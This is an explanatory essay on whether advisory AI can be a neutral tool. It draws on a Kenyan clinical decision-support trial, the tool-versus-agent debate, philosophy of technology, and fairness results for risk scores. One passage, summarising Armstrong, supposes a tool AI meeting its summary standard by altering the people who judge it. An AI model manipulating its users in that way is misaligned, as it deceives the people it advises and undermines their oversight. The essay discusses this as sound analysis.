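# Is a non-agentic AI system ever merely a neutral tool in human hands?

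## The claim that AI which only advises is an ordinary tool

Many AI systems only give a person a score, forecast, ranking, answer or draft, and the person decides what to do with it. These *advisory systems* lack *executive autonomy*, the power to act without a person approving the action first. People often call them neutral tools, in contrast to AI agents, which send emails or run code on their own. Leading models now often work as agents, but very large numbers of people still use AI for advice.

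NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case of such advice in Kenya. A four-month-old boy came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened to it, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect and started him on medication. Njeri told NPR that the boy would otherwise have "just gone home."

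The box came from AI Consult, a program that the clinic network Penda Health built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), who all work at Penda, OpenAI or Nairobi County, describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, the program checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow brings up an icon that the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that she must read and acknowledge before continuing. The program never writes prescriptions or refers patients, and the clinician makes every final decision.

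One could argue from cases like this one that a system without executive autonomy is a neutral tool, and that a neutral tool poses only *ordinary technology risk*, meaning harm from misuse, malfunction or accident that testing, standards, liability and monitoring can manage. If both claims hold, AI Consult needs only the kind of oversight that a clinic already gives its other equipment.

Whether advisory AI is neutral and how dangerous it is are separate questions. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle is *value-laden*, meaning that its design favours some outcomes over others, but its risks are ordinary. A nuclear warhead does nothing until someone gives the order. The *neutrality thesis* holds that artifacts carry no values and only their uses can be good or bad. Anyone who accepts it has to count the warhead as neutral, but hardly anyone would call the warhead's risks ordinary.

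### Tools and agents

According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, the term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. The passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two programs that both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the result for a user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A."

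Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky argued that the software has no reason to trick the user, because it has no overall aim that a trick would serve. It can still make mistakes, for instance by misinterpreting a question and ranking a poor option first. He thought that almost all existing software separated calculating from executing in this way, and that a much more general AI could too, though he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides so cleanly. He concluded that general AI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode, which is a weaker claim than saying its risks would be ordinary.

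Much depends on what "summarise" means. In an early reply, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong pointed out that a user can take in a driving route at a glance but not a plan to cure all disease. The best-scoring plan might be a long list of algorithms to implement, laboratories to fund and emails to send, which nobody could judge by reading it. The user would be choosing between summaries, so whoever set the standard for a good summary would already have determined much of the choice. If the standard were that people later agree the summary was good, a plan could meet it by altering the people. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky also answered that tool AI had similar problems of specification and safety.

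Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system, and one commenter objected that Karnofsky seemed to mean something more transparent and much less powerful. That objection looks right for route planners, but it is harder to apply to a large language model, whose workings its users cannot inspect. AI Consult gives a reason with each colour, but the same model generates that reason.

Karnofsky sorts programs into two kinds. A newer account from LawZero, a research organisation trying to build highly intelligent AI without goals of its own, treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases agency on three things: available actions ("affordances"), goal-directedness and intelligence. A language model with internet access has far more available actions than a weighing scale, because it can send emails and execute code while the scale can only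 display a weight. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. The more a system has of all three, the more agentic it is, and the LawZero researchers expect that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk.

Their examples of goal-directedness cast doubt on the first step of the two-step claim. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its observations has no preference, but it gains one if its makers artificially give one class double weight. A language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, but training on human feedback, or even the software around the model, can easily make it so. A system that only prints text may therefore still favour some outcomes over others.

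"Advisory" and "non-agentic" therefore mean different things. A *non-agentic system* pursues no goals of its own and takes no actions beyond giving an output to a person. AI Consult meets the condition about actions, but it is less clear whether it meets the one about goals, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on human feedback and Penda's instructions tell the model to treat some errors as more serious than others.

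### Four meanings of "neutral"

People use "neutral" for at least four properties of such a system, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on another.

Sometimes "neutral" means that the artifact carries no values. Philosophical arguments bear on this, and so do design records, which are detailed for AI Consult. Korom and colleagues mention hundreds of design decisions. Penda wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, and wrote examples into the model's instructions to make sure they did. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too drastically, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. It also chose speed over the better answers that slower reasoning models could give on hard questions, since late advice is no use to a clinician who has already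 explained the next steps to the patient. These choices seem sensible, but they also settle in advance how much a possible oversight should count against a clinician's time and attention. That is a fair case for calling the program value-laden, although a defender of the neutrality thesis could reply that the values are Penda's and the software merely reflects them.

Fornasiere and colleagues use "neutral" differently, to describe a system that prefers no outcome. They model this on the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way whether the person beneath the tree is good or bad. Finding out whether a system is neutral in this sense requires examining its training, particularly whether it receives any signal about the consequences of its outputs. Mathematical results about scores and forecasts are also relevant. Studies of users are of little help, because a system that prefers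 no outcome can still have a large effect on the people who read its outputs. For example, a storm warning can empty a beach even if the forecasting model has no preference about whether people swim.

On a third understanding, a neutral tool leaves the person's choice as it was, which a trial can test by comparing people with and without the advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the program AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The officers were free to accept, modify or disregard its suggestions. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the program. Patients' results did not clearly change. Treatment failed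 within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the program and 2.0% without. After adjustment, the difference favoured the program but was not statistically significant.

So the advice changed what clinicians decided, as its makers intended. Taken literally, this meaning of "neutral" excludes all useful advice, because advice that never changed a decision would be pointless. A more useful test is whether people still weigh the advice before they act on it. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Even on the assumptions most favorable to the clinicians, in at least 439 cases they did not fully follow sound advice when the panel thought they should have, so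 blind obedience was not the main problem in these clinics.

Advice can also change what people do before they accept or reject it. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the program. The clinicians had learned to avoid red alerts before one appeared, a change that a count of accepted and rejected alerts would not include. The researchers plausibly took this as a sign that the tool was improving clinicians' own practice.

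Finally, "neutral" can mean that responsibility rests wholly with the user. ReachMD reports that clinicians in the Kenyan trial kept full responsibility. Law and institutional rules determine who is formally responsible, but that person may not have been in any position to exercise that responsibility. Case records can show whether they were. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and at that pace a green tick might get very little thought. If a clinician lets the output stand as the decision instead of weighing it as advice, that is *delegation*, even when the rules still name her as the one who decided.

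Since 2016, a US federal statute has excluded certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes some of the conditions. The maker must intend the software to support a health professional and to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption just because a human makes the final decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite other available evidence to the contrary.

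### Who holds which part of the claim

The first step, that AI is just a tool, is a common saying. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, complains of constantly hearing it, along with the claim that only how AI is used matters. People who repeat the phrase may have no settled opinion about whether AI's risks are ordinary, and many who call AI a tool deny that it is neutral. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li seems to be one of them. Her remark, which Afifi-Sabet (2026) uses as a title, is *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*, which implies that tools do have values and that these come from people.

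*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent and not a tool. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself. Machines currently cannot, so Margaryan concludes that AI is a tool and should stay firmly under human control. This standard for agency is stricter than LawZero's and would exclude even a system with wide powers to act. But Margaryan also warns against becoming dependent on these tools and the logic they encode, which may reduce people's autonomy and exploit their attention. That warning implies that the tools are not neutral.

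Pope Leo XIV rejects neutrality with the phrase "never neutral" in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. The phrase contradicts the first step even for a system that only advises, but it does not by itself establish how large the risks are.

LawZero's researchers do not defend the whole argument, although they seek safety in a system that neither acts nor wants anything. They think engineers have to build neutrality, and they require it only of the component that estimates probabilities. They allow another component, which generates hypotheses and explanations, to produce misleading arguments so long as the estimator can check them. Fornasiere and colleagues also accept that people could misuse the finished system, and say that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. People who regard AI as a normal technology are more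 likely to support the second step, and they can hold that view without believing that any tool is neutral.

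## Philosophical arguments over whether artifacts carry values

Few philosophers of technology defend the neutrality thesis, but many other people believe it. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. She pointed out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. The philosopher Joseph Pitt is unusual in offering a full argument for the thesis. His chapter *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), takes its title from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker. Pitt discusses guns, bridges and a football stadium, but his argument applies to anything people make, including AI Consult.

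### Pitt's challenge to find the value

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He admits that this definition nearly settles the matter in advance, since artifacts such as bridges have no motives, so he also offers an argument. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs it from two premises: if an artifact embodies a value in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify that value empirically from the artifact, and nobody can do this. The conclusion is that artifacts embody no values, or embody them only trivially.

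Pitt mainly argues that nobody can find the values in an artifact. Suppose someone says that a low overpass embodies its planner's wish to keep certain people away from a beach. Pitt would lay out the blueprint and ask them to point to the value. They might point to the arrow marked with the bridge's height, but that is only a distance, and the blueprint has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt asks what principle makes one number a value and the others mere measurements. In the finished bridge, he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

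Pitt also asks whose value an artifact would carry. At his university, Virginia Tech, the president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a route to a professional career. The stadium is the same for all of them, so Pitt concludes that the values belong to the people looking at it.

The word "trivially" matters because Pitt does not deny that values go into making things. He thinks every human decision involves values, and an artifact results from many decisions by managers, designers, manufacturers and marketers. Even if all their values ended up in the product, nobody could tell them apart, and calling the product value-laden would mean only that people made it. Pitt says he has mainly defended this weaker position. It is also harder to refute, because he could accept everything in Penda's records about how its staff chose the threshold for a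 red alert and reply that making any product involves choices.

He defends neutrality partly because he worries that blaming machines excuses the people responsible. If a car's brakes fail, he argues, somebody neglected them or made them badly, and blaming the car lets that person off. Miller replies that the belief in neutrality also excuses people, such as arms dealers who say they only supply tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, which left them without scruples because technology seemed morally neutral. Both worries are good reasons to care about the dispute, but neither shows which side is right.

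### The Long Island bridges

The overpass example comes from a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, so Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. The bridges excluded them without a law, and continued to do so after public opinion had turned against segregation.

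The story, the best-known example of a value-laden artifact, may not be true. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Heyndels reports that Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence in 1999. In their chapter of the 2014 collection, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes mention doubts about whether Moses acted from racist motives and whether the bridges made the beaches unreachable by public transport.

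This matters less than one might expect, because Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, which Heyndels restates as "necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values". A single possible counterexample would refute that claim, so it is enough that a planner could build a low bridge out of prejudice and that it could work as intended. Heyndels also takes the historians' dispute as a point against Pitt, because it shows that people can investigate what an artifact is for and find evidence either way. Pitt would probably reply that all this evidence is about Moses, not the bridges. He grants that a planner's prejudice might explain why a bridge is low, but denies that the bridge therefore has the prejudice.

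### Dikes, benches and functions

Van de Poel and Kroes prefer the example of a sea dike, whose history is less doubtful. A sea dike exists to stop the land behind it from flooding. They argue that one can hardly describe this function without mentioning the safety of the people who live there, and engineers and lawmakers set the requirements for dikes with that safety in mind. A knife's function, by contrast, is cutting. Cutting bread may help to keep someone healthy, but one can explain what a knife is for without mentioning health.

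From such cases they derive two conditions for an artifact to embody a value. Its designed properties must be able to contribute to the value in suitable circumstances, and this must be because someone designed the artifact for that value. A pacemaker so badly made that it would probably kill its wearer fails the first condition, even if its designers meant well, and a device that does some good only by accident fails the second.

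An artifact may embody a value that people don't achieve when they use it. Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the value that designers intend, the value that the artifact embodies, and the value that people realise through its use. On this account, AI Consult plausibly embodies patient safety, since Penda designed it to catch oversights and it improved clinicians' decisions. It is less certain how far the clinics realised that value, because the tool's effect on patients' health is unclear.

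Miller disputes both of Pitt's premises. The first is that values must be identifiable. Miller argues that some values are effective precisely because people overlook them. Many cities divide their benches with high bars that prevent homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never notice. The second premise is that nobody can identify values. Miller points out that designers sometimes write them down. One computer game taught girls to program, and its design documents named gender equity as a guiding value. Where there are no such documents, Miller suggests asking why a feature is there.

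That suggestion leads to a sufficient condition. An artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary to perform it effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. This answers the puzzle about the blueprint fairly directly. The two numbers differ because the depth of the roadbed has an engineering reason, while the height of the bridge, if Winner's story is right, has no good reason except to keep buses out. The last requirement is demanding, though. A defender of the benches could say that the bars help older people stand up, and a critic would then have to show that this was not the reason, or not a sufficient one.

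Heyndels agrees with Miller that artifacts can embody values but thinks he argues for it badly. Miller's bench example does not refute Pitt's first premise, because people could identify the value even if they rarely notice it. To refute the premise, Miller would need an example of a value that nobody could identify, and he doesn't give one. Heyndels adds that the premise is vague because it doesn't specify who must be able to identify the value. Most people could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might.

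Miller and Heyndels also disagree about signs. Miller says that a danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights, since an unreadable sign would protect nobody. Heyndels replies that a defender of neutrality can accept this and still maintain that the same metal could carry any message.

In Heyndels's view, Pitt's real mistake is to describe artifacts as if they were only physical objects. A list of a bridge's materials, weights and dimensions includes no values, but it also omits the fact that the object is a bridge. Nor can a purely physical description express that a hammer is bad or broken. Describing something as an artifact requires mentioning its function and the intentions behind it. Biologists identify the functions of hearts empirically, as historians do for public works and anthropologists do for totem poles, which may strengthen a tribe's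 sense of identity without its members realising it. Heyndels argues that once we know a gas chamber's function was to murder people, there is no further mystery about which values it embodies.

This seems the best reply to the question about colours and weights, but it locates the value in the artifact's history and use as much as in its material, which Pitt might regard as a concession. Part of the remaining disagreement seems to be about words, especially since Heyndels also holds that only people are responsible for what artifacts do.

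The disagreement is more substantial when nobody intended the function. In 2009 two people posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels counts such a product as going against fairness if it contributes to social inequality, even if its makers meant no harm. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the camera would not embody racism, because nobody designed it for that. Many complaints about biased AI concern cases like this, so an account based only on designers' aims will miss them. But Heyndels's extension amounts to little more than the claim that the camera has unfair effects, which Pitt never denied.

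### Values without anything inside the object

Some philosophers study how artifacts change the people who use them, rather than whether artifacts contain values. Peter-Paul Verbeek, the other editor of the 2014 collection, argues in his chapter that technologies stand between people and the world and alter what people perceive and what they have to decide. His main example is ultrasound in pregnancy, which, like an advisory system, only provides information. A scan can show the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, which doctors read as a sign of its health. The fetus then appears as a possible patient, and its parents have a choice to make. The scan does not force anyone to have an abortion, but once the test exists, refusing it is also a decision for which parents may be held responsible.

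Verbeek does not think the scanner is a moral agent, although he says audiences keep asking whether he wants to blame cars for traffic accidents. He thinks moral decisions come from people and technologies together, and that designers and users can take responsibility for technology's influence only if they admit it exists.

Miller is sympathetic but doubts that the approach will convince anyone who doesn't already share it, because it relies on how people experience technology. Verbeek has written elsewhere that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero. It is hard to say which of them perceived the gun correctly. The objection has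 less force against the ultrasound example, because the parents face a new decision whether or not they feel any different.

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues without appealing to experience. He first makes the best case he can for a version of neutrality about consequences, which holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users act out of ignorance or have "vicious" preferences, meaning preferences we could condemn someone merely for having. The argument is that an invention affects the world only through people who use it or react to its possible use. If a user knew that the result would be bad, the user's preferences are at fault, and if not, the user's ignorance is, so the technology is not to blame in either case.

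Morrow then describes a case that this division leaves out. Inventions reduce the money, time or effort that things take, and people tend to do more of the things that now take less. He imagines Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show takes up more than nine hours of her day, so she goes to the local theatre instead. When a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, Iris starts going to Broadway, even though her tastes haven't changed.

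This is harmless, but the same mechanism can cause harm when many people respond to it at once. A commentary on Morrow from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives overfishing as an example. Each fisherman has an ordinary wish for a larger catch, and he could hardly empty the sea with a rod. Industrial equipment makes a huge catch easy, and the stock may collapse even though nobody is vicious. Morrow makes a similar argument about self-control. When a technology makes immediate pleasures easier to get, people with ordinary impatience give up more of what would have been better for them later.

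The commentator finds this plausible but not decisive. A fisherman who knows that he is helping to destroy the stock seems to deserve some blame, in which case the harm comes partly from his preferences. Technology can also make it easier to behave well, for instance by simplifying checks that everyone keeps to a quota.

Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, starts from almost the same picture and reaches the opposite conclusion. Iba treats a new technology as an extra route between two states of the world, like a tunnel that replaces a long way round. The route has no value in itself, and people reveal their own values by taking it. Iba and Morrow could agree about everything that happens after the tunnel opens and still disagree about what "neutral" means, because Iba asks what kind of thing can hold a value and Morrow asks whether users' faults explain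 all the harm. Morrow's question is more useful for anyone interested in risk, since it directs attention to what a system makes easier, such as avoiding writing an essay when a chatbot can produce a passable one in seconds.

Affordance accounts base a theory of embodied value on this kind of influence. An *affordance* is an action that an artifact makes possible for its user, as a chair makes sitting possible. Klenk (2021), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that artifacts carry values because they make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. He developed this account partly because he was dissatisfied with van de Poel and Kroes's. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, explains Klenk's objections. If a value comes from the designer's intentions, it can never change, because nobody can alter those intentions afterward. The value may also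 be impossible to know. And if two engineers made physically identical objects for quite different purposes, it would be unclear whose purpose counts. Heyndels answers the objection about change by counting later uses as well as original intentions, so an artifact can acquire a new value if most people come to use it for something else.

Tollon accepts Klenk's account but finds it incomplete, because people respond more strongly to some possibilities than to others. The same path may be merely a way out of the forest for one walker and the way home for another. The force of an affordance also depends partly on design. When Britain enrolled workers in pension schemes unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector employees rose by 37%, although they had the same options as before. In AI Consult, the same advice would have more force in a red warning than behind a yellow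 icon, because clinicians cannot skip the red warning.

Force is useful for comparing advisory systems, since designers can vary it without changing the advice. As a theory of value, however, the affordance account may count too many things as carrying values. Tollon mentions that a rock affords nut-cracking to a chimpanzee. If making an action more likely were enough to carry a value, the rock would carry one too, although nobody made it or chose its shape. Heyndels's emphasis on function and intention avoids that result.

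### Miller's condition and a bail score

Applying one of these arguments to an advisory system makes it easier to see what they achieve. Suppose a simple bail risk score gives a defendant points for factors such as missed court dates, past convictions and youth, then sorts the totals into low, medium and high risk. A judge sees the category and decides whether to release the defendant before trial.

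Miller's condition first requires a value-laden function. A bail score meets this part of the condition if we describe its function by the decision it serves and not by the arithmetic. A defender of neutrality will say that the score only estimates how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested, and that estimating is no more value-laden than measuring humidity. Van de Poel and Kroes say that a hygrometer's function is only to measure humidity, even when a museum uses it to protect paintings. But they add that a special museum hygrometer, if one existed, might have the protection of paintings as its function. A bail score is more like this special instrument, because its makers build it for one kind of decision and choose which outcomes it counts. These include missed hearings and new arrests, but not the job or home that a defendant may lose while in jail.

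The condition also requires physical features that are necessary for the function. The defender has a better case here, because the points and cut-offs perform the score's function, and they could be on any computer or on a sheet of paper. Miller holds that content always needs some material to carry it, but Heyndels's remark about the indifferent metal of the danger sign also applies, since the same paper could carry any other cut-off. The score meets the condition only if we relax "physical features" to something like van de Poel and Kroes's "designed properties". That change seems reasonable, since someone designs a cut-off just as someone designs the height of a bridge.

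Finally, the features must have no other reasonable justification, and the parts of the score differ on this. The number of points for a missed court date may be the number that best fits past records, which is a good reason for it, so the points do not meet the condition. The decision to predict arrests may also have a practical explanation, because courts have records of arrests but not of every crime. The line between medium and high risk is harder to justify. Records can show how many people with each total later missed court, but where "high" begins depends on how someone weighs a needless detention against a missed hearing. The cut-off therefore meets the condition, at least on the relaxed reading. A score that reported only a percentage would give a critic less evidence, because it would have no cut-off.

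A defender can still appeal to Pitt's claim of triviality. On this view, an official decided where to draw the line, that decision involved values like any other, and putting it into software adds nothing of interest. Miller's general answer is that artifacts last. New York built its subway with many staircases and few lifts, and making it accessible now would mean digging up much of it again. Software is often easier to change. Penda made its red alerts more lenient during development without rebuilding anything, and a court could presumably move a cut-off in an afternoon. Miller does give examples of software that proved hard to replace, such as the 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks that still controlled the US nuclear arsenal in 2016, but a short list of points is not much like a nuclear command system.

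Repetition is probably a better reason than durability for thinking that the cut-off matters. A judge who draws the line alone can draw it differently for the next defendant, but a cut-off built into a score reaches every judge who uses the score, in every case. Most of those judges had no part in choosing the cut-off and may not know that anyone chose it. Human decisions don't generally work this way, so this answers Pitt even if the value originally came from an official. How much the label influences judges remains an open question.

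### Whether AI is "just a tool"

Some defenders of neutrality expect AI to become an exception eventually. Iba says that sufficiently advanced AI systems might make value judgements of their own, and that he would then have to revisit his argument. The IEET commentator likewise thinks the neutrality thesis will lose much of its appeal once there are full artificial agents. Both remarks suggest that a system without goals is still neutral. Margaryan argues that AI is a tool because it cannot form intentions, but this does not show that AI is neutral. A sea dike has no intentions either, and if van de Poel and Kroes are right, it still embodies safety.

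Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, argues that we have to rethink whether artificial neural networks are instruments in the usual sense. The paper divides the history of technology into five stages according to how tools mediate between people and the world, beginning with passive extensions of the body and ending with neural networks. Neural networks are partly autonomous, their outputs are unpredictable, and people cannot see how the networks reach those outputs.

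Opacity and unpredictability do not by themselves give a system values, since a fair die is unpredictable but favours no outcome. They do, however, cause problems for Morrow's version of neutrality, which attributes any unforeseen harm to the user's ignorance. That is reasonable when the user could have read the manual, but even the makers of a large neural network may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The IEET commentator argues that Morrow's version makes neutrality too easy to establish, and that only blameworthy ignorance should count. If so, an opaque advisory system can cause harm without any fault in the user's preferences or knowledge. One could still blame the makers for releasing a system they did not understand, but that would no longer support the idea that everything depends on how people use it.

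A single value-laden artifact refutes the claim that, necessarily, all artifacts are neutral, but it does not show that no artifact is neutral or that no AI system ever is. Heyndels says explicitly that critics of the neutrality thesis can accept some artifacts as neutral, and van de Poel and Kroes themselves treat ordinary hygrometers as embodying no final value, meaning nothing that people want for its own sake. The examples of dikes, bridges and bail cut-offs therefore leave open whether some AI systems are like hygrometers in this respect.

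To show that no non-agentic AI system is ever merely a neutral tool, someone would need an argument that covers every such system. Pitt's remark that all human decisions involve values is general enough, but it applies equally to spoons. A more informative argument would identify something every predictive system has to do and show that doing it always favours some outcomes over others. The hardest case for such an argument would be a system that reports only a probability and serves no particular decision.

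## What formal results show about scores and forecasts

Few advisory systems report a bare probability. AI Consult shows a colour, and a bail score shows a category. Turning an estimate into a label like these requires a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

### Flags and the cost of errors

Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a patient has a serious infection, then either flags the patient to a doctor or shows nothing. A false alarm, in which the program flags a patient who is well, costs C_FP (for "false positive"). A miss, in which it fails to flag a patient who is ill, costs C_FN (for "false negative"). Among many patients with the same p, a share 1 − p are well, so flagging them all costs (1 − p) × C_FP per patient on average. Flagging none of them costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

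p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a patient is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If two programs with these thresholds both estimate a patient's probability of illness at 0.3, only the one with the lower threshold flags the patient.

The formula also works backwards. A threshold t makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Even a natural-looking default of 0.5 treats missing a serious infection as exactly as bad as ordering an unnecessary blood test. Every threshold between 0 and 1 implies some ratio, even if nobody who built the program considered how bad each error would be. The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that correct results do no harm. A more detailed version would need more judgements about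 how bad each outcome is.

People disagree widely about the right ratio. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for criminal risk scores in which a miss is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Those ratios correspond to thresholds of about 28% and 6%. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending would be high risk under the 6% threshold but not the 28% one. Someone who thought a needless detention was worse than a missed offence would set the threshold above 50%.

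The same judgement can enter earlier, during training, through the double weighting that Fornasiere and colleagues mention. If the makers count every ill patient twice, a true probability of p becomes 2p/(1 + p), so the patient at 0.3 now appears at about 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags everyone whose true probability is above one third, which is the correct threshold for someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who saw only the figure of 46% could not tell that ill patients had been counted twice.

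### Reporting only the probability

A defender of neutrality could reply that the program should report 0.3 instead of the flag and let the doctor apply her own threshold. If the makers have not weighted the training data, this removes the cost ratio from the program, which is a real gain.

But someone still has to decide which event the probability refers to, and over what period. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes recidivism as future arrest, which is different from reoffending. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, two people who commit the same offences can have different chances of arrest, and a perfectly accurate program would rate the person in the closely watched neighbourhood as the higher risk. The data that Chouldechova analysed record what defendants did within two years,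 and using one year or five could rank the same people differently.

The probability also depends on the data the program uses. Kleinberg and colleagues describe each person by a list of features, and take the probability to be the share of people with those features who have the property being predicted. If the makers add a feature, that share can change. A program with no information about individuals could give every patient the overall rate, say 10%, and it would be right in the sense that 10% of them had the infection. Different probabilities for the same patient can all be accurate in this way, and the makers choose between them when they decide which data to collect.

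These choices matter more the further the target is from what the user cares about. A doctor wants to know about the infection itself, whereas an arrest is a substitute for a crime. In the infection case, Pitt could fairly call the value trivial, since any answer has to answer some question.

### Competing tests of fairness

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that Northpointe sold to courts. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labeled low-risk. Northpointe replied that the label was equally reliable for both races, because the same share of Black and white defendants labeled high-risk went on to reoffend. This property is called predictive parity.

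Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, according to the records. Her main result is an equation that holds for any yes-or-no label:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

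Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate.

In a simplified example, each group has 1,000 people, who reoffend at the rates found in Broward County. A hypothetical score labels 60% of the reoffenders in each group high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

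| | Group with 51% reoffending | Group with 39% reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 306 | 234 |
| Others with a high-risk label | 204 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False alarm rate | 42% | 26% |

The label is equally reliable for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to be labelled high-risk if they belong to the first group. Moving the cut-off does not solve this. Chouldechova also found large differences at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set the bar for "high risk" too low.

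She also showed that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of people in the two groups who do not reoffend differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false alarm rates. In the example, if the label added twelve months, such people in the first group would serve nearly two months longer on average than those in the second.

This result concerns labels, so one might hope to escape it by reporting only probabilities. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues closes that route. They consider three conditions:

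- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same share of positives. To see why, let r be the share of positives in a group, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to r, so rx + (1 − r)y = r, and therefore (1 − r)y = r(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, r must also be the same, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method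 can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the two groups have nearly the same share of positives.

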